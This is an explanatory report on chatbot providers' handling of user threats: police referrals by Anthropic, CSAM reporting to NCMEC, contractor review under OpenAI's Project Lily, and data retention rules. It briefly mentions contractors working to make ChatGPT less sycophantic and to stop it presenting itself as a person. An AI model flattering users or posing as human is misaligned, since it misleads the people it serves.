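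Anthropic was also judging a threat against itself. It told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". The Journal found that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police. Nobody outside the company knows whether it uses Claude chats in that process. Its staff do face real danger. Days after the rifle message, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

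### The "diary" in Florida

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday, September 26, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" right now. At 1:07 the next morning, she wrote that this was the "last chance", that she was done, and that she had got a new gun that day. The times and wording come from the arrest report, as relayed in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026).

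Anthropic's human reviewers read these messages and reported them to law enforcement. The time of the report is not public, but court records show a charge filed on September 30, so they reported her no more than about four days after her first message. Deputies from the Lee County Sheriff's Office, which she had threatened, arrested her at home without incident. The charge is a second-degree felony with a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

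The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, said she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". According to Constantin, the court appointed a public defender and set November 2 for her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant normally enters a plea. No outlet appears to have reported what happened at the hearing.

### A police visit in South Korea

On November 24 a man in his 40s, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports that Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which alerted the South Korean police. On December 2 officers went to his home in Namyangju, with a special operations unit on standby. They found no explosives. The man said he had cursed at the chatbot as a joke.

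| Case | Time from message to police action | What Anthropic gave the authorities | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | About 90 hours before Anthropic notified the police | A description, without the messages | No arrest or charge by September 4 |
| Florida | Arrest and charge within about four days | A report of her statements; the arrest report quotes them | Felony charge, with arraignment set for November 2 |
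| South Korea | Eight days before the police visit | The messages and user information | No explosives found; authorities still considering a criminal case |

Anthropic seems to have treated the messages differently from case to case. It withheld them in San Francisco but sent them to the FBI in the South Korean case. In Florida, investigators could have obtained the wording from Anthropic or from the woman's devices. The company may have changed its policy after August or applied different rules to different agencies, but it has not said whether it did either.

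### Joke, venting, fiction or intent

A reviewer could read the same words, saying that someone has bought a rifle and is targeting a man, in a joke, an angry customer's outburst, a line of dialogue for a thriller, or a true statement.

Specific details don't prove that a user is planning an attack, because they are easy to make up and also appear in jokes and thrillers. Suppose that five in every 1,000 users who write about planning an attack intend to carry it out, and that 60% of those five name the model of rifle, compared with 30% of the others. Reading "AR-15" then raises the chance of a real plan from 0.5% to about 1%. Facts from outside the chat, such as police records of earlier visits to the user's home, can be much more informative, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

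The Florida messages contained a target, a weapon and a time, which is about as explicit as a threat can be. But the woman said "right now" and then wrote again almost 20 hours later, apparently without having done anything. A reviewer could conclude that she was venting, but could also see that her anger had lasted all day and that she now had a gun, which it would probably have been reckless to ignore.

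Users' later explanations are also weak evidence. A man who had planned a shooting would also tell the police that he was joking. The woman's remark about a diary may explain why she didn't expect a reader, but it doesn't show whether she would have gone to the sheriff's office, because people write plans in diaries as well as fantasies.

Threats against a chatbot's maker may be especially likely to be venting. A user who is furious with Claude has an obvious target in the company that built it, just as an angry caller might threaten a bank while talking to its call centre. The South Korean user was also across the Pacific from the building he threatened. His location was a reason to doubt that an explosion was imminent, though it didn't rule out that he had help or plans to travel.

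Claude can get better evidence than a reviewer can, because it can ask the user whether he means it, what has happened, and whether anyone is in danger. A user who is writing a novel would probably say so, and one who has bought a rifle and wants to be talked out of using it might say that too. The quotations from the Florida chat do not include Claude's replies, so it is unclear whether Claude asked such questions.

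### What an arrest proves

Only the Florida referral led to an arrest, but this is weak evidence that it was correct and the San Francisco one was a mistake. Florida's law covers written threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, so the alleged crime is the threat itself, and deputies could arrest the woman based on the same messages that Anthropic's reviewers had read. The arrest shows that the deputies also read the messages as a threat, but it adds little evidence about whether she would have carried it out. Whether she really had a new gun would be better evidence.

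Lee County's sheriff also has a low bar for arrests. In May 2022 his office arrested a 10-year-old over a text message about a school shooting. "This child made a fake threat, and now he's experiencing real consequences," the sheriff said, according to WINK News' *Arrest made after school shooting threat at Patriot Elementary in Cape Coral* (2022). The boy said he had texted a joke to a friend. In WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022), legal experts explained why the sheriff himself could face a charge under the same statute as the boy. If deputies arrest people for threats they believe are fake, an arrest can't confirm that a threat was real.

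A conviction would not show that the user was dangerous either. A court may have to decide the legal question of whether typing a threat to a chatbot counts as threatening anybody when the writer expects no human to read it. The sheriff's office learned of the threat only because Anthropic's staff opened the chat and passed it on.

The lack of an arrest in San Francisco also does not prove that Anthropic was wrong to call. Suppose a company would accept 49 needless police visits to stop one shooting. It should then report anyone with at least a 2% chance of attacking, and 49 in 50 of the people at that threshold will be harmless. Individual outcomes are therefore very weak evidence of whether a decision to report was right. A large set of referrals would be stronger evidence if somebody followed up each one and recorded whether the user had the weapon, had chosen a target or had taken any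 other step towards an attack.

### What a mistaken referral costs

A referral can do lasting damage before anyone has established whether the user was dangerous. The woman in Florida faces a possible prison sentence, and news sites published her name within days of her arrest. Even if prosecutors drop the case, an employer who searches for her will find the accusation first. Deputies went to her home because of a message she wrote to Claude at one in the morning, and she had just claimed to have a new gun. Someone could have died if she had reached for something when they knocked.

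In Namyangju the visit ended calmly, but the man could still face prosecution. The police identified him by his IP address, which belongs to an internet connection rather than a person, so in a shared flat officers might question the wrong tenant. That mistake would be harder to correct if they could compare what the tenant told them only with the company's summary of the messages, as in San Francisco.

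Reporting a user can also harm other users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says the Florida woman was apparently unaware that employees could read her chats. Now that her case is public, people with violent thoughts they would never act on have a reason to keep them from Claude. Some will lose a harmless outlet, and others will miss a suggestion to call a crisis line that they might have accepted. A few dangerous people will also stop writing to Claude about their plans, and reviewers will lose the chance to notice them.

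None of this makes the Florida referral unreasonable. The commentator Markus Brinsa, who criticises Anthropic's secrecy in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, says he isn't arguing that the company should have stayed quiet in either of the American cases. The harm depends heavily on what happens after the call, which the company can partly influence. It could send the full exchange, say how confident its reviewers are, and mention signs that the user is in distress, so that the police might bring someone trained in mental health.

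### What Anthropic's policies allow

Two documents cover what Anthropic may tell the authorities, separate from the usage policy that covers what people may do with Claude. Under the privacy policy in force since September 10, the company may share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The danger need not be imminent, and because the clause includes property, it could cover a user who plans to burn down an empty warehouse.

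Anthropic's policy on government requests is stricter. It requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, before the company discloses user information, except in an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death". Dellinger assumes that Anthropic used this exception in Florida. But Anthropic would not have needed the exception if it made the report on its own initiative, because the privacy policy allows such reports.

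The difference between the documents may explain the odd sequence of events in San Francisco. Anthropic could have volunteered a warning under its general power to prevent harm, then treated the officers' wish to see the messages as a government request that needed a warrant. This is a guess, because the internal policy Anthropic cited isn't public. The position would also be awkward to defend, because if the threat was urgent enough to report without a warrant, the emergency exception would seem to cover the messages too.

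Both documents leave Anthropic a great deal of discretion. "Good faith" allows for sincere mistakes, and the policies don't state how likely "serious harm" must be. They also don't say who decides, how fast, or what happens to conversations that a reviewer reads and decides not to report, including whether that decision stays on the user's record. OpenAI has at least published a general test of imminent and credible risk, and a count of its recent referrals.

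Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, and Michael Moreno, a former researcher there, have studied such gaps. On November 23 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published their paper *AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*, which examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say on their websites. This method can show what a company tells its users, but not how its reviewers respond to a threat.

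*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) argues that AI firms struggle to put their promises of responsibility into practice partly because accountability is spread among executives and system designers. Accountability for a referral is also spread among several people. An engineer sets the score that triggers a flag, a reviewer judges the text, and a manager may approve the referral. If the police then frighten an innocent person, each employee involved can reasonably say that somebody else made the decision.

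### Should the threshold be public?

The best argument for keeping the reporting criteria secret is that people could evade published ones. If Anthropic announced that it reports users who name a weapon, a victim and a date, a careful attacker would leave out the date. An exact list could also help someone send the police to an enemy's home, since they would know what to type if they had a few minutes at that person's unlocked laptop. And a published checklist might make reviewers feel bound to dismiss a frightening conversation that lacks one item, as may have happened at OpenAI with the Tumbler Ridge account.

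A company also has a more self-interested reason not to publish its standards, because a plaintiff can hold it to them, but for everyone else that is a reason to favour publication.

The evasion argument is weaker than it looks. It depends on users reading policy documents before they threaten anyone, and the Florida woman apparently did not know that a human might read her chats. A cautious attacker who does know can already avoid review by keeping the plan out of Claude or by running an open model on a home computer. Secrecy mainly affects people who know about the monitoring but keep using Claude, and who would change their wording if they knew the rule.

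Publishing the threshold would let users decide what to confide, and would let outsiders ask whether Anthropic applies the same standard to a threat against a sheriff as to one against its own chief executive. It might also make the company more consistent, since reviewers would have a written rule to apply, which a wrongly reported user could cite in an appeal. Where the law requires nothing, "safeguards depend largely on each company's policies," says Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, in CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026). On December 3 a coalition of state and local prosecutors in the US urged companies to expand their safeguards against people using AI to plan gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). If companies respond by reporting more users, a public standard would help outsiders see when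 they had gone too far.

Anthropic could publish its standard for calling the police and still keep secret the phrases and scores that trigger a flag, which would help people avoid detection. An attacker would gain almost nothing from a published rule that a senior reviewer must believe there is a realistic chance of serious violence and must give the police the relevant messages. Anthropic could also set a public time limit for handling threats to kill. OpenAI aims to review suicide alerts for trusted contacts in under an hour, and a similar target would have made it clear whether a call on Tuesday about a message from Friday was as fast as Anthropic intended.

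## Reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once they know about it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide for themselves when to tell the police about a threat of violence. Online companies now file millions of CSAM reports a year, and the results are the best available guide to the effects a legal duty to report threats might have.

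### The duty to report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that has run a national reporting channel, the CyberTipline, since 1998. The duty applies once a company has actual knowledge of the material. The company doesn't have to search for it, as the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) explains. If a company chooses to scan, it must report what it finds.

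In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, meaning contact with a child for sexual purposes. It also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*, but these fines do not apply to over-reporting.

NCMEC examines the reports, tries to work out where the offence happened and makes them available to police. In the US, a report goes to the lead agency of a regional task force on internet crimes against children, which assigns it to local police, according to the California State Assembly. Most reports go abroad because American companies have users worldwide. In 2025, 77% concerned uploads by users outside the US.

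### Known images and new ones

Hash-matching works well for known images because people have already judged them. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list NCMEC shares with companies. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies had access to the list at the end of 2025, and it held more than 12.1 million hashes.

An exact hash changes if anyone alters the file at all, so a match almost certainly means the two files are identical. Other kinds of hash tolerate small changes, so software can recognise an image that someone has cropped or compressed. If the company sets the tolerance too high, the software will also match innocent pictures.

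For a new image, including one generated by an AI model, a classifier has to estimate whether the person shown is a child and whether the image is sexual. Age is hard to judge because a 17-year-old can look like an adult. Text is even harder to classify, since an adult telling a chatbot about abuse they suffered as a child may use many of the same words as an offender.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that AI systems flag possible cases and that people review them before a company reports anything. It also recommends that reports of suspected enticement include enough of the conversation to make the meaning clear. These are recommendations to the industry, so they don't prove that OpenAI's staff read every case before reporting it.

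### What OpenAI's counts show

OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports containing 74,559 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, and 126,597 reports containing 126,226 pieces in the first half of 2026, a 69% rise in reports. The number of reports in the first half of 2025 was already 80 times that of a similar period in 2024, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). ChatGPT's user base grew far less than 80-fold, so most of that earlier increase must have come from something else, such as better detection or more people uploading images.

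The counts don't show how many offenders used ChatGPT, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image and counts follow-up reports with new information separately. It reports people who upload CSAM as well as people who ask its models to produce it. The counts also don't show how much OpenAI's software missed or how many reports NCMEC confirmed.

OpenAI's reports average almost exactly one piece of content each. Yet in April 2026 the company recommended that providers bundle related files by user or incident instead of filing one report per file. If someone uploaded 40 illegal images, bundling would produce one report instead of 40. The average suggests that OpenAI was not bundling much, though a mixture of large bundles and reports with no files could produce the same figure. If the company follows its own advice, its number of reports could fall sharply without any change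 in the amount of abuse.

### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* recounts Bloomberg's finding, six months after the Times article, that Amazon had been scanning data collected to train its AI models and that all of its reports were hash matches with known CSAM. None of the material was AI-generated. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons.

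Amazon also said it had deliberately scanned with an over-inclusive threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC could not check the matches because Amazon sent it neither the files nor their hashes. In its defence, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable because the data came from third parties. It had set up a separate channel to keep them apart from its more useful reports.

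By the end of the year, NCMEC had received 1.5 million AI-related reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides them as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI training data, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, from other reports | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
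| Users putting a CSAM file into an AI tool without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | More than 133,000 |

Even excluding Amazon's reports, about 40% were too vague for NCMEC to tell what role AI had played. NCMEC also listed the companies whose reports lacked enough information to locate the offence more than half the time. The list includes xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, Character Technologies, which runs the companion-chatbot service Character.AI, and the image-generation company Invoke AI. OpenAI is not on the list, which is better evidence about the quality of its reports than the number it filed.

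### Whether anyone opened the file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. Police may repeat a private search without a warrant if they learn nothing significant beyond what the private party found. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1984 to a damaged package in which a freight company's employees had found white powder. Under the same rule, if a Google employee opens an image and reports it, a police officer can usually open it too. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open an image that only software has matched.

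In *United States v. Wilson*, a 2021 case summarised by the legal website Justia, Google reported Wilson's email attachments to NCMEC after a hash match. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them. An officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then described the images in detail when applying for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home.

In *United States v. Luke Wilson*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the officer had violated the Fourth Amendment. The court found that the officer saw images that no Google employee had seen in Wilson's account, and learned new facts from them. It also found that the government had not proved that the images an employee once reviewed were exact duplicates of Wilson's. Even if they were, the court said, an employee's review of another person's copy did not remove Wilson's privacy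 in his own.

The Second and Fourth Circuits have since agreed with the Ninth, while the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh take the opposite view. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), Google reports a suspicious file without further review if it matches a hash in the company's collection. If it doesn't match, an employee looks at it and may add its hash to the collection. People had reviewed three of the four illegal files in Brillhart's Google accounts, and software had matched the fourth. In a passage quoted in the legal blog post *CA11*, the court reasoned that the computer had only saved one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded.

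That is persuasive for exact hashes, because the officer sees the same picture the employee saw. It is much less persuasive when software matches files that are only similar. In a Wisconsin case about a Snapchat video, NCMEC had confirmed the video by matching it to "visually similar files", according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The state's supreme court still sided with the police. With a threshold as loose as Amazon's, an officer could open a reported file and find an ordinary family photograph.

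Prosecutors don't always lose their evidence after a violation. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), a Google employee had viewed 31 files and the police opened more without a warrant. The Fourth Circuit found this unconstitutional but allowed the evidence, because time had passed and Lowers had consented to a search of his phone. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld a warrant in *United States v. Braun* even after setting aside an agent's descriptions of files that nobody at the reporting companies had opened. Police can therefore avoid most of the risk by applying for a warrant before they look, though this adds work to each report.

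The Supreme Court could settle the disagreement. The defendant in the Wisconsin case has asked it to hear his appeal, and the justices were due to consider the request on September 28, according to the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026). Another petition, *Blocker v. United States* (2026), concerns a Seventh Circuit ruling from May, published by FindLaw, that a Dropbox user had consented to a search by accepting the company's terms of service. If that view prevailed, it would matter much less whether an employee had opened the file.

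Human review probably matters more for chatbot conversations than for images. No one has reviewed an earlier copy of a new conversation, so the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning would not obviously cover a chat that only a classifier had flagged. *Lowers* also suggests that a company reviewer's reading lets the police look without a warrant only at what that person read. If a reviewer reads 20 messages and the company hands over two years of chats, a court could treat the rest like the files that Google's employee never opened.

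### The load on NCMEC and the police

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. Fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos were unique. Once analysts have labelled a file, software recognises further copies, so staff can focus on new material and don't have to look at the same abuse again. NCMEC identified about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. It found them through warnings from companies, its own automatic alerts and manual review of chats and files.

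NCMEC separates reports that give the police enough information to act on from "informational" reports, which lack detail or contain images that many people have already reported. It counted more than 18.8 million actionable reports and 4.5 million informational ones. These add up to more than the number of reports received, and NCMEC doesn't explain why. Depending on which total is right, between 81% and 88% of reports were actionable.

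The standard is low because it concerns what a report contains, not what results from it. Investigators quoted in Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say* complained of thousands of tips a month from Meta. Some tips described nothing criminal. Others pointed to a possible crime, but the images, videos or text needed to pursue it were missing or redacted.

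Such tips may waste more police time than Amazon's did. NCMEC could see that Amazon's reports contained nothing to investigate, but an officer has to open and read a tip from Meta to discover that the important image is missing. About 1.9 million reports in 2025 each concerned a particular US state. If officers spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 317,000 hours, a year's work for about 175 people, before they investigated anyone.

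Stanford's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, based on interviews with 66 people from industry, law enforcement and civil society, found that officers were overwhelmed by the volume of reports. Many interviewees still considered the system enormously valuable. NCMEC's reporting form includes a box marked "File Viewed by Company". If the company ticks it truthfully, an officer may not need to apply for a warrant to open the file.

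### A duty to report threats of violence

A new duty to report can increase reports quickly. Companies sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after the REPORT Act, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC considers the new figure a more realistic picture of the crime, and much of the increase probably consists of cases that companies used to ignore. But the act's fines may also have led companies to report doubtful cases. If a duty to report threats had the same proportional effect, OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter would rise to about 2,500.

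Police would find reports of threats harder to use than reports of known images. A judgement about an illegal image applies to every later copy, but somebody has to assess each threat separately. In the earlier example of planned attacks, about 14 out of 15 of the cases left after human review were still harmless. There is also no equivalent of NCMEC for threats, to merge duplicates, find the right police force and prioritise urgent cases. The reported Canadian idea of an expert panel would cover part of that job. Without such a body, a legal duty to report threats would send every report directly to the police.

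A law could at least specify what a report must contain. OpenAI recommends that CSAM reports include account details, the content itself, the location where available, the sequence of events and a clear label on urgent cases. Anthropic's report to the San Francisco police would not have met this standard because it left out the messages.

Deciding what should trigger the duty is harder. If it applied only to threats that a company knew about, as section 2258A does for CSAM, a company could reduce its obligations by looking less. If the law required scanning, defendants could argue that the company was searching on the government's behalf. The private-search rule doesn't cover government agents, so the requirement might make some attackers harder to convict. A duty based on knowledge still seems the safer choice in the US.

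Whatever triggers a report, the authorities would need a way to discourage useless ones. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and it now names the worst performers. The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into tech giants CSAM* describes an inquiry that Senator Charles Grassley opened in April 2026 into eight companies that had sent 81% of the previous year's reports. NCMEC later told him that all eight had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The inquiry may not have been the only cause, since NCMEC had noticed better reports from Amazon, xAI and Grindr early in the year, around the time that Bloomberg exposed Amazon's false positives. For threats, police could publish the share of each company's reports that gave them something to investigate,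 which would give companies a reason to hold back their weakest cases.

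## Who may read a conversation and how long it is kept

A chatbot company may have people read a user's conversations even if it doesn't suspect the user of anything. In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media revealed Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve the model. The conversations don't need to have been flagged, and the contractors work separately from the teams that look for threats and suicide risk.

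Safety reviewers read conversations for a different reason, but they depend on the same company's decisions about what to store, who may open it and when to delete it. Those decisions also determine what a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

### What the contractors see

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts, reports that the project's contractors can read whole conversations but don't see usernames. Their instructions include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as a person.

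According to Miranda's *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (2026), a contractor reads what the user wrote, summarises what the user seems to want, and assesses four possible replies. The contractor marks at least three passages in each reply, explains what is good or bad about them, and scores the whole reply from 1 (useless) to 7 (hardly possible to improve). The work reportedly pays more than $50 an hour. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that one reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other.

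Above the prompt, contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. Contractors presumably need the summary to judge whether a personalised reply suits the user, but it makes the user much easier to recognise.

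Suppose someone asks about a custody hearing and names nobody, but the summary includes that the user repairs church organs and lives in a town of 20,000 people. If one person in 10,000 does that job, the town has about two organ repairers, and a contractor who knows the area could probably work out which one asked about the hearing.

Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those working on AI personalisation may see some of it.

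### What the privacy filter misses

Before contractors get a conversation, OpenAI runs it through a model called Privacy Filter, which is supposed to find and remove personal information. OpenAI claims in *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* that the filter detects far more than standard tools do. But as Constantin notes, OpenAI acknowledges on its page for the model that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited.

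Short conversations are a weak point for this reason. "Jordan" could be a friend, a country or a brand of shoes, and in a two-line chat the filter has little to go on. Long conversations give it more context but also more details to catch. If a filter removes each personal detail with probability *r*, and a conversation contains *n* of them, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − *r*ⁿ

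A filter that catches 98% of details would miss at least one in 18% of conversations with ten details and in 45% of those with thirty, assuming its mistakes are independent. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rate for Project Lily.

A filter that removed every name and address would still leave private details in the conversation. OpenAI can't remove the illness from a medical question or the debt from a financial one, because the contractors are supposed to work out what the user wants. Removing identifiers makes it harder to connect these details to a person, but the contractors still read them.

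### What opting out does

OpenAI shares chats for model improvement by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can stop this by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls in Settings, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Opting out should also keep new conversations away from the Project Lily contractors, because OpenAI says people may read chats to improve its models only if the user has not opted out.

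The training opt-out has several gaps. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that new conversations will stay out of training, which leaves older ones available. If someone who has opted out clicks the thumbs-down button under a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A user who rates one bad answer this way could share a long chat about their marriage. Voice conversations and some data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have separate controls.

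Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access to ChatGPT for sensitive cybersecurity work, is also an exception. OpenAI may use what these users write in Daybreak sessions to improve its models even if they have opted out, because it wants to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

Opting out of model training doesn't prevent safety review. OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside service providers to open a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix problems, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history or train models, but they remain open to safety review because OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

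### How OpenAI replied

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before the story appeared and afterwards pointed to a help page, according to Constantin. Miranda writes that OpenAI had never explicitly told users this. That seems too strong, since two days after the story Tech Times UK found a policy that allowed staff and service providers to read chats to improve models. But few users would have come across it.

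The documents a user would most likely check disclosed much less. In August, OpenAI's help page on model training explained that ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations, but did not mention that people might read them. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated four days before the story, covers training and vendors in its sections on using and disclosing data, but does not mention human readers there. A user could read both carefully and conclude that only software would process their chats.

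Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about their privacy and that "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. It says it does this only for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first.

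### The providers' written rules

OpenAI states its current retention rules in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its privacy policy. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* contains most of its rules for consumers. The Google and Microsoft columns show the retention periods those companies published in 2025 for the Gemini app and for OpenAI's models on Azure, respectively.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude, consumer plans) | Google (Gemini app) | Microsoft (Azure) |
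|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in back-end storage, or five years if the user allows training | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours with activity saving off | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring |
| After a flag or human review | No fixed limit for banned content or accounts | Chats up to two years, classifier scores up to seven | Reviewed chats up to three years, separately from the account | No longer period published |
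| Who may read | Authorised staff and outside service providers | Safety reviewers; also people improving the model, if the user allows it | Trained reviewers, including contractors | Authorised employees, with a manager's approval |
| Does deleting or opting out stop review? | Opting out stops reading for model improvement, not safety review | Refusing training does not stop safety review | Deleting does not remove chats already reviewed | Only an approved exemption stops human review |
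| May flagged text train models? | Depends on the user's setting, with exceptions; no separate rule for flagged text | Yes, for the safety team's own models, under an earlier policy | Reviewed chats may help improve Google's models | Not without the customer's permission |

Anthropic can store a chat for two years instead of 30 days if its classifiers flag the chat as breaking its usage policy. The rule does not require a person to confirm the flag and makes no exception if a reviewer later dismisses it. Because most flags for rare harms are wrong, many of the chats that Anthropic keeps longest may belong to people who did not break the policy.

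The seven-year limit for classifier scores is harder to justify. A score contains less private information than the conversation, but it may record that software once marked a user as violent. Anthropic could delete the text after two years and keep the score for another five. During those five years, nobody could check whether a user marked as violent had been writing a novel.

After banning a user, OpenAI may keep their data to protect its services from fraud, abuse or other violations. This could help it recognise a banned user who returns, which it failed to do in the Tumbler Ridge case. But OpenAI gives no maximum period, so someone who was wrongly banned can't tell when it will delete their chats.

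OpenAI also does not promise to delete a chat that it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the user's account. If the copies it prepares for Project Lily's contractors meet that description, a user who deletes a conversation after reading about the project may be too late to remove them. Google stores reviewed chats separately, so deletion there can also come too late.

According to AiNews, users who let Anthropic train on their chats also agree to have them stored for five years, though deleting a chat keeps it out of future training. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train its safety team's models on flagged conversations even if the user had not agreed to training. There is a good argument for this, because volunteers' chats alone would include few examples from people trying to hide misuse. But it also means that wrongly flagged chats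 are used for training without the user's agreement. Anthropic could reduce this problem by training only on flags that a reviewer had confirmed, plus a small sample of dismissed ones to train the classifier to recognize false alarms.

### Business exemptions and what they cost in detection

Companies can buy more privacy than individuals get. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data from business customers, and it deletes what they send through its programming interface after 30 days. Customers can also ask for zero data retention, according to ConductAtlas. The provider then stores neither the request nor the answer once it has responded. A hospital might insist on this before sending patient records.

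Under its 2025 rules, Microsoft does not store the prompts and answers of Azure customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring, so its employees have nothing to review later. Software can still check the text as it arrives.

ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, is less strict. According to a guide by the privacy software company Usercentrics, conversations remain available to the customer, but OpenAI's employees may open them only to resolve incidents, recover a conversation with the user's permission, or when the law requires it. Automated tools may still classify the content and record the results without keeping the original text.

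If the user with the rifle used an app whose developer had zero data retention, the provider could score each message on arrival and block any that were plainly dangerous. But it couldn't compare the third evening's messages with the first evening's or show the exchange to a reviewer. It also couldn't run an improved classifier on the old messages a month later.

The app's developer might keep its own records and notice the pattern, but a small company that sells a writing assistant probably has no safety team. The provider has a safety team but has agreed not to keep the records that would show the pattern.

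According to OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, the company would retain an image for manual review if its software detected possible child sexual abuse material, even if the customer had zero data retention. The legal duty to report such material helps explain this exception.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs from its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, for 30 days for safety purposes, on every platform that offers these models. Business customers who use them must therefore accept limited storage and review. The policy does not change the terms for older and less capable models or the rules for consumer plans.

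The policy is good evidence that Anthropic thinks checking messages one at a time is not enough for its strongest models, because the company could lose customers who care about confidentiality. It doesn't show how much misuse the records reveal. Anthropic could show that by publishing the number of serious cases it found only by looking back over several days of messages.

Keeping conversations for thirty days is also a compromise. It lets a reviewer connect three evenings of messages about a manager, but not follow a plan that develops over most of a year.

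### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to tell people why they are collecting personal data, who will receive it, and how long they will keep it or how they will decide how long. This information must be clear and easy to find. Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, companies may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as they need it for the purpose it is used for.

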